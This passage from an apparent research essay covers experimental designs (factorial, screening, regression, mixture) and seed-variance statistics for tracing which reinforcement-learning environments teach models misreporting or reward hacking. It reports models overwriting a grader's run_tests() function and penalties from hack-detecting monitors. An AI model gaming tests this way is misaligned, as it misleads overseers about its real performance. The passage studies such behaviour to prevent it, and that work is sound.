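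The next size up, 64 runs, can do this. To build one, the experimenter lists all 64 mixes of the first six environments, then uses a rule for each of the other two to decide which mixes include it. For example, a mix gets environment 7 if it contains an even number (0, 2 or 4) of environments 1, 2, 3 and 4, and it gets environment 8 if it contains an even number of environments 1, 2, 5 and 6.

If 16 runs are too many, Plackett–Burman designs, introduced in 1946, can use fewer. The number of runs can be any multiple of four, and N runs can test up to N − 1 environments, so 12 runs are enough for eight. These designs are for screening, or picking out the few causes that matter from a long list, and Plackett and Burman treated interactions as negligible. George Box's article *Finding The Active Factors in Fractionated Screening Experiments* explains that in ordinary fractional designs, each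 interaction merges with only one estimate. In a 12-run Plackett–Burman design, an interaction between two environments spreads over the estimates for all the others, which makes it harder to trace.

| Design for eight environments | Runs | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Add-one | 9 | Each environment's effect on the baseline |
| Leave-one-out | 9 | Each environment's effect on the full mix |
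| Plackett–Burman | 12 | Main effects, if there are no interactions |
| Resolution IV | 16 | Main effects, if no three-way or higher interactions matter |
| Resolution V | 64 | Main effects and all two-way interactions, on the same condition |
| Full factorial | 256 | Everything |

These figures assume one run per mix, and noise between runs would raise them.

If only a few environments matter, a fractional factorial on all the environments is also a full factorial on those few, whichever they turn out to be. Box and Hunter point out that 32 runs can screen 16 factors so that any three of them form a full factorial, repeated four times.

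This would help with the earlier example of ten environments, in which environment X raises misreporting by 18 points on its own, and Y and Z do so only together. The add-one and leave-one-out designs both missed Y and Z, but Y and Z each have a main effect of +4.5 points, and X has one of +13.5. A resolution IV design for ten environments takes 32 runs and would detect all three. But if the design aliases the three-way interaction of X, Y and Z with the main effect of a harmless environment, that environment would appear to change the rate by 4.5 points, as much as Y does. The experimenter could distinguish the harmless environment from a real cause by training a few more mixes.

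### Grouping environments into families

A production mix may have hundreds of environments, too many for even a screening design. An experimenter can sort them into families and add or remove each family as a unit. A full factorial on three families takes eight runs, however many environments they contain. If one family matters, a second experiment can split it into smaller groups.

Li and colleagues did this without describing it in these terms. Their math training consisted of two datasets, DeepScaleR (competition problems) and CountDown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They also trained on each separately, with the same settings:

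| Training data | Average code score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.46 |
| DeepScaleR | 60.60 |
| CountDown | 29.59 |
| Both | 64.23 |

CountDown, one of the two math datasets, had an add-one effect of −37.87 points on its own, but the math family as a whole had an effect of −3.23, which seems harmless. Adding the two datasets' separate effects predicts a score of 22.73 when both are included, so the interaction is +41.50 points, larger than any interaction between families. Treating the puzzle datasets as one family also hides an interaction, of +14.72 points. These results, too, appear to come from single runs.

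The breakdown may also help explain the collapse on HumanEval. CountDown alone gave a HumanEval score of 23.78%, close to the 25.00% for math and puzzles together. Perhaps CountDown causes the collapse, DeepScaleR normally prevents it, and adding puzzles weakens that protection. The family-level design can't test this because it never separates the two math datasets.

Li and colleagues grouped environments into families by subject, but someone looking for the source of reward hacking would do better to group them by suspected flaw, for instance by putting all environments with editable tests in one family. Removing the whole family would then reveal its effect even if any one of its environments is enough to produce reward hacking.

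### Regression on random mixes

Another way to handle many environments is to train on random mixes and fit a formula to the results. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, did this with individual training images. For each image in the test set, they fitted

predicted f(S) = θ₀ + the sum of θᵢ over every i in S

where S is the set of training images and θᵢ is a weight for image i. This formula is purely additive. Their f was the margin by which a network favoured the correct label over the best wrong one.

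Ilyas and colleagues worked at a scale that isn't possible with language models. They trained 300,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Each network used a random half of the 50,000 training images and took 17 seconds to train on a single processor. The fitted formulas predicted the average margins of networks trained on new random halves with a correlation above 0.99. They also predicted the effect of removing chosen groups of images from the full training set, with a correlation of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a second dataset.

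The method needs far fewer runs when the units are environments. Eight environments give nine unknowns, a weight for each and a constant, or 37 if every pair is included. Random mixes are less balanced than a designed fraction, so they usually need somewhat more runs for the same precision, but the experimenter can stop or continue at any point. Training is still the main expense, as *DsDm* (2024) stresses about the original method. Ilyas and colleagues used the same networks for all 10,000 test images, so they didn't have to train new ones for each image. With any design in this section, a developer could likewise test one set of trained models for misreporting, sycophancy and other dispositions, in as many evaluation contexts as needed.

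*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows what each weight θᵢ measures when every item enters the training set independently with probability p. With unlimited data, and without the penalty that Ilyas and colleagues used to push small weights to zero, θᵢ equals the average effect of adding item i to a random selection of the others. If p is one half, this is the main effect. The paper also proves that the remaining error of the best additive formula is the sum of all the squared interactions, suitably scaled.

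By the theorem, the best additive formula for Li and colleagues' code scores leaves 38% of the variation between the eight mixes unexplained. It predicts 56.3 for math and puzzles together, which is more than 11 points too high.

The weight also depends on p, the probability that each kind of training is present. For code, the weight is 12.4 when p is 50%. When p is 10%, most backgrounds are nearly empty and the weight is 6.8, close to the add-one effect. When p is 90%, the weight is 24.6, close to the leave-one-out effect. A weight reported without p therefore omits the background it was measured against. Ilyas and colleagues found a related effect when they fitted formulas to subsets of different sizes, which were better at predicting different kinds of removal.

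Additive formulas will probably fit environments less well than images. Saunshi and colleagues explain the formulas' success by stability: two large random training sets that overlap should produce similar networks, and greater stability limits how large the interactions can be. One environment out of eight might change the outcome a lot, whereas one image out of 50,000 seldom does. They also found that additive formulas fitted worst for images near the decision boundary, where the network is almost undecided. Part of this is an artefact, because they measured error relative to the size of the margin, which is small there by definition. Even so, developers would most want to predict the behaviour of a model that is close to the point where it starts cheating.

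### Are most interactions small enough to ignore?

Every design smaller than the full factorial relies on an assumption about the effects it leaves out. *Principles and Guidelines for Experimental Design*, from the statistics software maker JMP, describes the principle of effect sparsity, that relatively few effects account for most of the variation. It suggests using at least twice as many runs as there are effects likely to matter. By that rule, a 16-run design could handle about eight such effects. A related principle, hierarchy, is that main effects tend to be larger than two-way interactions, which tend to be larger than three-way ones.

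Engineers have examined these regularities in 113 data sets from published factorial experiments, none of which involved training language models. Box and Hunter expected high-order interactions to be negligible under conditions of "smoothness and similarity", where the outcome changes gradually or the alternatives behave alike. They advised experimenters to treat this assumption as tentative and check it as results came in.

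The assumption holds for the eight models of Li and colleagues on MBPP but not on the average code score, which includes HumanEval. On MBPP, code has a main effect of +3.45 points, and no other effect exceeds 1.55 on Box and Hunter's scale, so a small fraction of the full design would have worked well. On the average code score, the math-by-code interaction (7.39) is about as large as the main effect of math, and the three-way interaction (5.22) is larger than the main effect of puzzles. If the HumanEval result is a formatting failure, it is weak evidence about programming skill, but it does show that a measured rate can change abruptly when two kinds of training are combined.

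Dispositions may well be worse in this respect. The example of flattering and candid replies had a tipping point, so it was not smooth. Sparsity is also doubtful if a mix contains many environments with the same flaw. Suppose there are eight hackable environments, and any one of them is enough to raise misreporting from 2% to 20%. In a full factorial design, 255 of the 256 mixes contain at least one of them and misreport at 20%. Each environment's main effect is only 18/128, or 0.14 points, so after 256 runs the experimenter would conclude that none of them matters.

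The typical mix in this example contains too many environments. If each environment were present with probability one eighth, a given environment would often be the only one, and its regression weight would be 7.1 points. If all eight were necessary to produce misreporting, sparse mixes would almost never show it, and leave-one-out runs would be much more informative. The best design depends on which of these patterns the developer suspects, so it makes sense to start with the baseline and the full mix and repeat the earlier additivity check, comparing the change between them with the sum of the main effects. With eight redundant environments, the change is 18 points and the main effects sum to 1.1, a clear sign that the main effects leave out large interactions. A close match would be less informative, because two-way interactions cancel out of this comparison.

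## What must be held fixed, and how many repeat runs are needed?

The designs so far specify only which environments a mix contains. An experimenter also has to decide how many steps (updates of the model's weights) to train on each environment. Removing an environment frees its steps, and what the experimenter does with them changes what the comparison measures.

### What fills the gap

Suppose the full run trains on four environments, A, B, C and D, for 250 steps each. The experimenter could leave out D in three ways:

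| Rule | Steps on each of A, B and C | In place of D | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the run | 250 | Nothing | 750 |
| Refill with the others | 333 | Nothing | 1,000 |
| Substitute | 250 | 250 steps on a neutral or repaired environment | 1,000 |

Shortening the run when D is removed leaves training on the other three environments unchanged, but the model gets a quarter less reinforcement learning overall. If a disposition grows with any reinforcement learning, D will seem to have caused it. Refilling the run with the other three environments keeps its length the same, but the measured effect then combines the removal of D with a third more training on the others.

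In an invented example, a model misreports 2% of the time before training on the mix. Each environment adds to that rate in proportion to its number of training steps, and the environments don't interact. After training on the full mix, the model misreports 10% of the time.

| Environment | Points added by 250 steps | Leave-one-out effect, shortened | Leave-one-out effect, refilled |
|---|---|---|---|
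| A | 4 | +4 | +2.7 |
| B | 2 | +2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | +2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −2.7 |

D does nothing, but with refilling it seems to prevent misreporting, because removing it means more training on the three harmful environments. B seems harmless because it is exactly as harmful as the average of the environments that replace it. Each refilled effect compares one environment with the average of the other three, so the four effects sum to zero. If all four environments were equally harmful, refilling alone would make every effect zero. The earlier example in which either environment was enough also gave zero effects, but because of an interaction.

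If a developer will train for 1,000 steps with or without D, the refilled effect is still the right way to predict what deleting D would do, but it shouldn't be read as a description of what the model learns from D.

Refilling can also exhaust an environment's tasks. *LinMix* (2026), a paper on choosing pretraining data, points out that giving a source far more than its natural share means repeating its data, with diminishing returns after a few passes. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new rollouts each time a task repeats, but a task it now passes every time adds nothing to the update. The model may therefore learn little more from 333 steps than from 250.

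Substitution avoids both problems if a suitable substitute exists. One option is a neutral environment, but the experimenter can't know that it doesn't affect the disposition without testing it. Another is a repaired version of the original environment, which keeps the same tasks but closes the loophole in their scoring.

*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to prevent reward hacking, compares models trained on the same problems with and without a loophole in the grader. The project, which Neel Nanda and Josh Engels advised, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on LeetCode programming problems. The grader called a function named run_tests(), and the loophole let the model replace the real tests by writing its own function of that name. After 200 steps, models trained with the loophole exploited it on about 79% of test problems, compared with about 0% for models trained without it.

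The repaired version also dropped the sentence in the prompt that mentioned the grader's function, so the two versions differed in slightly more than the loophole. A comparison with a repaired environment measures only the effect of the flaw. If the tasks themselves taught a disposition, both models would acquire it and the difference would be zero. The business training that Anthropic removed from Claude might be an example, since hard bargaining can be profitable without any bug in the scoring.

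### Mixture designs

The difficulty with refilling applies to any mix defined by proportions. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) writes the goal of training on several domains as a weighted sum of the expected reward in each, with weights that sum to one. Lowering one weight therefore means raising another, which breaks a factorial design's assumption that the experimenter can set each factor independently.

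Chemists and engineers have the same problem with alloys and blends. The statistician Henry Scheffé laid the foundation for experiments on them in articles of 1958 and 1963, according to *50 Years of Mixture Experiment Research* (2006). In a mixture design, the factors are the proportions x₁, x₂ and so on. The simplest of the formulas in NIST's *Simplex-lattice designs*, part of a handbook from the US standards agency, is

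f = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_q x_q

where βᵢ is the outcome when component i makes up the whole mixture. The formula has no separate constant, because the proportions always sum to one and a constant would merely add the same amount to every β. For the same reason, the empty mix ∅ has no place in it. Training on nothing isn't a set of proportions, so a mixture design has no baseline from which to measure an add-one effect.

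Scheffé's quadratic formula adds a term βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ for each pair to allow for interactions. NIST illustrates it with yarn spun from three plastics, where the outcome is how far the yarn stretches. Polyethylene alone has a fitted value of 11.7 and polystyrene alone 9.4, so simple averaging predicts 10.55 for a half-and-half blend. The fitted coefficient for the pair is 19.0, which adds 19.0 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4.75 and gives 15.3, the average of the three such blends tested.

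Fitting this formula requires testing each environment alone and each pair in equal parts, which takes 10 mixes for four environments and 36 for eight. None of these mixes contains more than two environments, so a developer who plans to train on all eight should add some mixes near the intended one.

Mixture designs normally assume that only the proportions matter. NIST's *What is a mixture design?* suggests treating the total amount as an extra factor when this assumption is doubtful. It is very doubtful for reinforcement learning, because a model may discover a loophole only after many steps, so an experimenter would want to test each mix at two or more training lengths.

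*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) shows how a fixed total makes results harder to interpret. Its models were trained on deductive and abductive reasoning tasks (abduction means inferring a likely explanation), with a total budget of about 220,000. A mix of 140,000 deductive and 60,000 abductive tasks gave the best overall result. A larger abductive share improved abductive reasoning but could lower scores on other kinds of task. Because the total was fixed, such a loss could come from adding abductive tasks or from removing deductive ones. These results concern capability, but the same ambiguity would affect results about a disposition.

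### Order, stopping point and other settings

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 learned several domains at once, whereas the developers of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash trained a separate model on each domain and then merged them. Removing an environment from a joint run changes the batches throughout, while removing an early environment from a run with stages gives every later stage a different starting model. Experimenters should at least keep the remaining environments in their original order, and could treat order as a factor if they have reason to think it matters. They also have to keep settings such as batch size the same, which Li and colleagues did not do when they added math to their mixes.

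The result can depend on which checkpoint (saved version of the model) the experimenter tests. In *Steering RL Training*, hacked answers outnumbered correct ones after about 80 to 100 of the 200 steps, so a test at step 50 would probably have made the environment look harmless. Timing can also change a leave-one-out result. If hacking took over at step 90 in the full mix and at step 150 with one environment removed, that environment would have a large effect at step 120 but might have none by step 200, because it only made hacking take over sooner.

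Capabilities show the same pattern more smoothly. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the success rate R during a run to a curve that rises and levels off. In slightly different notation from theirs, it is

R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_half / C)^s)

where C is the compute used so far, R₀ is the success rate at the start, R_max is the eventual ceiling, C_half is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and s sets the steepness. Take two runs that start at 0.20, have a ceiling of 0.60 and have s = 2, but reach the halfway point after 2,000 and 3,000 GPU-hours. At 2,000 GPU-hours they are 8 percentage points apart. At 16,000 they are less than 1 point apart. Khatri and colleagues also found methods that led at small budgets and fell behind at larger ones, so an early comparison can get even the sign wrong.

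The experimenter can stop every run at the same step or at the same level of skill. Stopping at the same step is more useful for predicting what deleting an environment would do if the rest of the schedule stayed the same. Matching skill would show whether two equally skilled models still differ in disposition. A score on separate tasks with sound grading is a safer measure of skill than training reward, because a model can raise its reward in a hackable environment by cheating. Matching on reward might therefore compare an honest model with a less skilled one that cheats.

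Picking the best checkpoint from each run, instead of the last, can change the result. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) tests AI agents on improving small language models. Models that the agent Claude Code trained from Qwen3-4B-Base scored 30.13% on science questions at the end of training, below the original model's 31.94%. The checkpoints labelled "Proxy Best" scored 33.33%. The training therefore looks harmful at the final checkpoints and helpful at the "Proxy Best" ones, although the gain is smaller than the variation between seeds. Testing several checkpoints and showing the whole curve avoids relying on one choice. An experimenter who can run only one test should fix the stopping rule before seeing any results.

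### Why more test answers don't replace more runs

Two runs of the same mix differ even when only the random seed changes. The seed affects the order of tasks and which attempts the model samples, and early differences can grow because the model learns from its own attempts. Each repeat therefore has to be a new training run with a different seed. Thousands of answers from one trained model give a precise rate for that model, but they don't show what another seed would have produced.

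Let σ be the standard deviation of the true rate between runs of one mix. If an experimenter trains r models and collects n independent test answers from each, the variance of the estimated f(S) is approximately

σ²/r + p(1 − p)/(rn)

where p is the average rate. Suppose σ is 4 percentage points and p is 10%. One model with 1,000 answers gives a standard error of 4.1 points. Collecting 10,000 answers from it lowers that only to 4.0, while training a second model and collecting 1,000 answers from each lowers it to 2.9.

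*Why2Speak* (2026) gives a clear example from reinforcement learning. It trained three models with a reward for accuracy and three with a reward for faithful reasoning, then compared them on a behavioural measure called the dependence gap:

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Faithfulness | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

The gap was statistically significant within every run, but in the three accuracy runs, its sign was different for the second seed than for the other two. An experimenter who ran only the second seed would have confidently drawn a conclusion that the other two contradict. The average gap is 0.056 larger for the faithfulness reward, with a standard error of 0.054 when treating each run as one observation, so the experiment can't establish that the rewards differ.

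*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe, changing only the seed, to measure how much results vary between otherwise identical runs. This variation was about twice as large as the error bar usually reported, which covers only the sampling of test questions.

Uncertainty should be computed from one average per seed, because episodes that share a seed aren't independent. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), which isn't about training language models, did this with 10 seeds, averaging three test episodes for each. *Steering RL Training* instead averaged 30 scores for each test problem, 10 from each of three training seeds, and then ran a significance test across problems. Such a test can show that these particular models differ on this kind of problem, but it largely leaves out how much the result might change with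 three new training runs.

### The precision of each design

With σ at 4 points and a budget of eight runs, and with enough test answers to ignore the second term, the designs compare as follows:

| Estimate | How the eight runs are used | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Three-factor factorial, each mix once | 2.8 |
| Add-one effect | Four mixes, each twice | 4.0 |
| Leave-one-out effect | Four mixes, each twice | 4.0 |
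| Two-way interaction | Either a three-factor factorial or a 2×2 design with each mix twice | 5.7 |

The main effect compares the average of four runs with the average of the other four, so its standard error is √(16/4 + 16/4) = 2.8. An add-one effect compares two runs with two others, so its standard error is √(16/2 + 16/2) = 4.0. The factorial's smaller standard error helps only if the experimenter wants the main effect, which matches the add-one effect only if effects add. If A matters only when B is absent, a precise average over both cases can't replace a rough estimate for the case the developer cares about.

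An interaction estimate is less precise than a main effect estimate because it is a difference between two differences. In a 2×2 design with N runs, each of the four mixes gets N/4 runs, so the average for each mix has variance 4σ²/N. The interaction adds and subtracts all four averages, so their variances sum to 16σ²/N and the standard error is 4σ/√N, twice the 2σ/√N for a main effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many runs, so estimating an interaction with a standard error of 2.8 points takes 32 runs, compared with eight for a main effect. The gap between A's add-one and leave-one-out effects is this same interaction, so measuring it that precisely also takes 32 runs.

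In practice, even more runs may be needed. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (Gelman, 2023) assumes an interaction half the size of the main effect. Detecting it with the same reliability then takes 4 × 4 = 16 times the sample. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting the interaction, and interaction estimates that reach significance are, on average, more than three times too large.

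The factor of 16 depends on that assumption, as Gelman stresses. If a treatment has no effect on one background and a large effect on the other, the interaction is twice the main effect, and both take the same number of runs to detect. Both invented cases of misreporting fit this pattern, with main effects of 9 points and interactions of 18 points in size. An experiment large enough to detect the main effects would also detect the interaction in these extreme cases, but could easily miss a milder one.

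The calculations also assume that the experimenter knows σ. A factorial experiment that runs each mix once and estimates every effect has no repeats from which to estimate σ. Three repeat runs give only a rough estimate. If results are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for σ runs from about half to six times the standard deviation of the three runs. Running many mixes twice and pooling the spread within each pair gives a more precise estimate, if the mixes are about equally variable.

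### Many comparisons with one reference

An add-one or leave-one-out experiment measures every effect against the same reference mix. Suppose a developer trains the full mix once and ten leave-one-out mixes once each. If the model from the full-mix run happens to misreport 4 points more than the long-run average for that mix, all ten effects will be 4 points too high, and every environment will look partly to blame.

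Extra runs of the reference mix make every comparison more precise. With σ at 4 points, one run of each mix (11 runs) gives a standard error of 5.7 points per effect. Two more runs of the full mix (13 runs) lower it to 4.6 for all ten effects. For k environments and a fixed budget, the best split gives the reference about √k times as many runs as each of the other mixes. A full factorial doesn't depend this heavily on any one mix, because it has no single reference.

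More comparisons also produce more false alarms. If ten harmless environments each had a separate 5% chance of looking significant, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%. Comparing them all with the same reference lowers that chance somewhat, but makes false alarms more likely to occur together. Testing ten environments for five dispositions in two evaluation contexts requires 100 comparisons, and about five would look significant by chance.

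The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, an effect would have to exceed about 2.8 standard errors instead of 2. This makes real effects harder to detect, so it may be better to use the first round only to identify suspect environments, then retrain the relevant mixes with new seeds. The effects then have to be estimated from the second round alone, because the first-round estimates for the chosen environments are probably exaggerated.

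### How much do runs vary?

*Steering RL Training* calls it critical to run multiple seeds, and its results show why. It used three seeds for each of its interventions, such as penalising answers that a monitor flagged as hacks. In most runs, the intervention either prevented hacking completely or left 40–60% of the model's answers as hacks. With a penalty from a 90% accurate monitor, the model learned to hack in one of three runs, and the average hacking rate was 15%. That average would fit one run near 45% and two near zero, so it doesn't describe any of the three models. An experimenter who ran only one seed would have judged the penalty a success or a failure depending on which seed they used.

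Ordinary measures of skill usually vary less. *SD-Search* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool, and its average score had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across five seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained 7- and 32-billion-parameter models to write code, with three seeds per condition. Besides the share of problems solved, it measured how often the models' programs failed by exceeding resource limits, which is closer to a behaviour.

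| Work | Seeds | Measure | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SD-Search* | 5 | Questions answered correctly | 0.8 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 32B | 3 | Problems solved | 0.5 or less |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 7B | 3 | Problems solved | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 32B | 3 | Resource-limit failures | 1.3 and 3.3 |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym* | 3 | Five benchmarks | Mostly 1 to 3, at most 6.9 |

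The 32-billion-parameter models solved almost the same share of problems regardless of seed, but varied more in how they failed. If dispositions behave similarly, seed variation in a benchmark score will understate the variation in honesty or cheating. The *ParetoRSI-Gym* figures come from models that AI agents trained, so they aren't a clean measure of variation in reinforcement learning. The assumed σ of 4 points is therefore high for a skill, but may be far too low for a disposition with a tipping point.

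### Rare behaviours

Suppose a mix leads to hacking in one run out of five, and a model that has learned to hack does so half of the time. The average hacking rate is 10%, but the standard deviation between runs is 20 points. With three seeds, there is a 51% chance that none would show hacking, and it takes 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In an eight-run factorial, the standard error of a main effect would be 14 points instead of 2.8, and reducing it to 2.8 would take 200 runs. For outcomes like this, counting the runs that learned to hack is more informative than averaging the hacking rate across all runs.

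A behaviour can also be rare within every model. If none of n test episodes shows it, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes in which the behaviour never appears. Distinguishing a model that misbehaves in 0.2% of episodes from one that does so in 0.1% takes about 23,500 episodes from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. More test episodes help only to compare those two models, and the experimenter still needs runs with other seeds to find out whether the environment caused the difference. Tests that provoke the behaviour more often would require fewer episodes, although they may measure behaviour in a different context from the one of interest.

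### What repeat runs cost

Each run in *Steering RL Training* took about three hours on four H200 GPUs, or about 12 GPU-hours, so 200 runs would use about 2,400 GPU-hours. At that scale, a developer could repeat every mix in a moderately sized factorial experiment several times.

Khatri and colleagues worked at a very different scale, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total to study how to train models on math problems. They ran leave-one-out tests on parts of their training recipe, such as the formula for updating the weights. Each test reverted one part to an older version and retrained an 8-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours. The logic of the design is the same for environments, although they tested parts of a recipe and measured capability. With eight environments, a leave-one-out design with three runs of each of the nine mixes would take 27 runs, or 432,000 GPU-hours at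 this size, which is more than their whole study used.

To limit the number of runs, they repeated only the full recipe. Three runs gave an error margin of about ±0.02 for the ceiling on the success rate, and they used this margin to judge all the other comparisons. That is reasonable if results vary about as much between runs for every version of the recipe. It would be risky when measuring a disposition, because removing an environment could bring the mix close to a tipping point, where the seed affects the result much more than it does in the full mix.

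One result from Khatri and colleagues shows why a margin is useful. Computing the model's final layer with higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 when they added it to an early version of the recipe, but removing it from the finished recipe hardly changed the ceiling. The 0.09 gain is far larger than the margin, so the difference between the two tests is unlikely to be noise. They kept the higher precision anyway, arguing that a part that seems redundant in one recipe can still prevent instability in another.

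They also found that, in stable recipes, a curve fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a run closely matched the success rates over the next 8,000. A developer who trusted such forecasts could stop later runs early to save compute. But a similar forecast from the first 50 steps in *Steering RL Training* would probably have missed the reward hacking, so a developer studying a disposition that can appear suddenly has to complete the whole run.

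## Why do the effects of environments fail to add up?

Repeat runs can show that two environments interact, but not why. What a developer should do depends on the reason. If one environment teaches a trick and another rewards it, repairing either may be enough, but no repair is needed if the interaction arises only because a rate can't exceed 100%. At least four mechanisms are plausible, and several could operate in the same run. Most of the numerical evidence comes from studies of capability.

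### Environments change the same network

All the environments in a mix adjust one set of weights, so training on one kind of task can duplicate or damage what another taught. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, tried to locate the damage. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open reasoning model, on math, programming, question answering and creative writing, with 5,120 examples of each. They trained one model on each domain alone, one on all four in sequence, and one on equal amounts of all four in every batch. These are the scores on math benchmarks:

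| Training | Math score |
|---|---|
| None | 43.19 |
| Code | 59.63 |
| Math | 66.84 |
| Question answering | 55.31 |
| Creative writing | 39.78 |
| Code, then math | 66.49 |
| Code, math, then question answering | 59.90 |
| Code, math, question answering, then writing | 57.66 |
| All four jointly | 64.80 |

The four add-one effects sum to +48.80 points. If they were additive, the joint model would score 92.0, but it scored 64.80. Duplication probably explains much of the gap, because code, math and question answering each raise the math score when added alone and may teach some of the same things. Math and question answering also require the final answer in the same format.

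Duplication can't explain why the effect of question answering changes sign. Training on question answering alone raised the math score by 12.12 points, but adding it after code and math lowered the score by 6.59. Each figure comes from a single run, though Ding and colleagues found a smaller drop of the same kind in a Phi model.

The effects of training on math and question answering could fail to add up if the two domains push the whole network in opposite directions. A domain's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would alter performance fastest. The cosine similarity between the two domains' gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones, stayed near zero throughout joint training. The gradients consistently conflicted in some components of the network and agreed in others.

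Training on different domains also changed mostly different neurons. Any two domains shared at most about a third of their most-changed neurons, compared with the tenth expected by chance. But math and question answering shared about two thirds of their most active neurons. Training on question answering could therefore harm math by changing neurons that math uses, even if math training had barely changed them.

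The most direct evidence comes from undoing part of the question-answering update. Ding and colleagues selected neurons that were heavily used in both domains, that question-answering training had changed a lot, and that training on the two domains had moved in opposite directions. Restoring a 1.3% selection to its earlier values raised the math score from 59.90 to 61.25, recovering about a fifth of the loss. Restoring a random selection of the same size lowered the math score slightly. Restoring a larger selection of 9.8%, which also included parts of the attention layers, recovered 57% of the loss and lowered the question-answering score by only 0.13 points.

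They also give a formula that shows how an update can do damage without opposing the earlier gradient. If L is the math loss (the error that training tries to reduce) and later training moves the weights by δ, then

change in L = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the gradient of L before the move and H is its curvature, suitably averaged along the way. The first term is zero when δ is at right angles to g, but the second can still be large.

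The same expansion gives a formula for interactions. Suppose environment A moves the weights by a, and B moves them by b. If the loss is quadratic, the change from both together minus the sum of the separate changes is

interaction = aᵀHb

For example, take a model with two weights, x and y, that both start at 0, and a loss of ½(x + y − 1)². Environment A raises x to 1 and environment B raises y to 1. Either change alone reduces the loss from ½ to 0, but both together overshoot and leave it at ½. A and B interact even though they change different weights, because the loss depends on the sum x + y.

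Dispositions depend on the same network, so environments could interfere with each other's effects on honesty in this way too. This is a conjecture, because the experiments measured only capability.

### Gains and losses that cancel

*To Mix or To Merge* found much less interference. It first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million example responses. It then trained a separate model on each of math, coding, science, instruction following and agentic tool use for 400 steps, and one joint model on all five for 1,000 steps.

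| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Trained on the matching domain | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (math) | 56.04 | 77.66 | 81.20 |
| AIME 2025 (math) | 51.30 | 70.42 | 73.39 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 55.92 | 65.00 | 63.21 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.68 | 53.79 | 53.62 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 38.44 | 59.52 | 61.22 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 50.05 | 59.14 | 60.74 |

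The joint model matched or beat the specialist on most benchmarks, although it trained for only about 200 steps per domain on average. The domains changed many of the same weights, with much more overlap than expected by chance, and moved them in slightly similar directions. Domains can therefore change the same weights without conflicting.

A small average difference can also hide larger effects in both directions. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, the joint model scored about 3 points higher than the math specialist. *To Mix or To Merge* reports that joint training helped on 16 problems, hurt on 11 and made no difference on 3, but its table of per-problem results shows 12 gains, 9 losses and 9 ties. Rounding can't explain the mismatch, because each problem's score is based on 64 attempts and a single attempt changes it by 1.6 points.

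Many of these differences are small enough to be chance, but seven are more than two standard errors from zero, with four gains of 21 to 50 points and three losses of 12 to 23 points. Each of these two models therefore does better than the other on some problems, although models trained with new seeds might gain and lose on different ones. A misreporting rate could also hide opposing changes if an environment made a model more honest about failed tests and less honest about skipped steps. Reporting the rate for each type of test episode would help show this.

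### The model's attempts depend on the rest of the mix

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so the update from environment B depends on what the model has learned elsewhere. The formula for the interaction treats this update, b, as fixed. Suppose A teaches the model to read the test files before starting work. The model then does the same in B, notices a loophole, and earns reward by exploiting it. B's tasks and scoring are unchanged, but b is different because the model is now training on different attempts.

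Some capability results look like this at first. In *To Mix or To Merge*, training on any one of the four other domains left the tool-use score within 0.6 points of its starting value. Yet the joint model scored 1.6 points higher than the tool-use specialist, as if the other domains help only when the model also practises using tools. Perhaps the joint model applied reasoning habits from math and coding to the tool-use tasks and received reward for them.

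Another result in the study suggests a different explanation. Merging the weights of the separately trained tool-use and coding models, with no further training, raised the tool-use score to 62.28, higher than the joint model's. The two models had never learned from shared attempts, so this gain must come from how their weight changes combine. Comparing joint training with merging can help explain other interactions too, because an interaction that appears only in joint training is more likely to involve shared attempts.

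One possible interaction of this kind appeared when the study asked each model to judge whether its own written reasoning supported a correct answer. The average score was 83.3 before reinforcement learning, between 77.0 and 91.1 for the five specialists, and 82.3 after merging their weights. The joint model scored 58.1, below the 74.6 predicted by adding up the specialists' separate changes. But the joint model trained for 1,000 steps instead of 400, which might have caused some of the decline. The grading may also have contributed, because it treated any reply without a readable verdict as a judgement that the reasoning was insufficient. Checking one's own reasoning is also a skill, although it is closer to honesty than solving math problems is.

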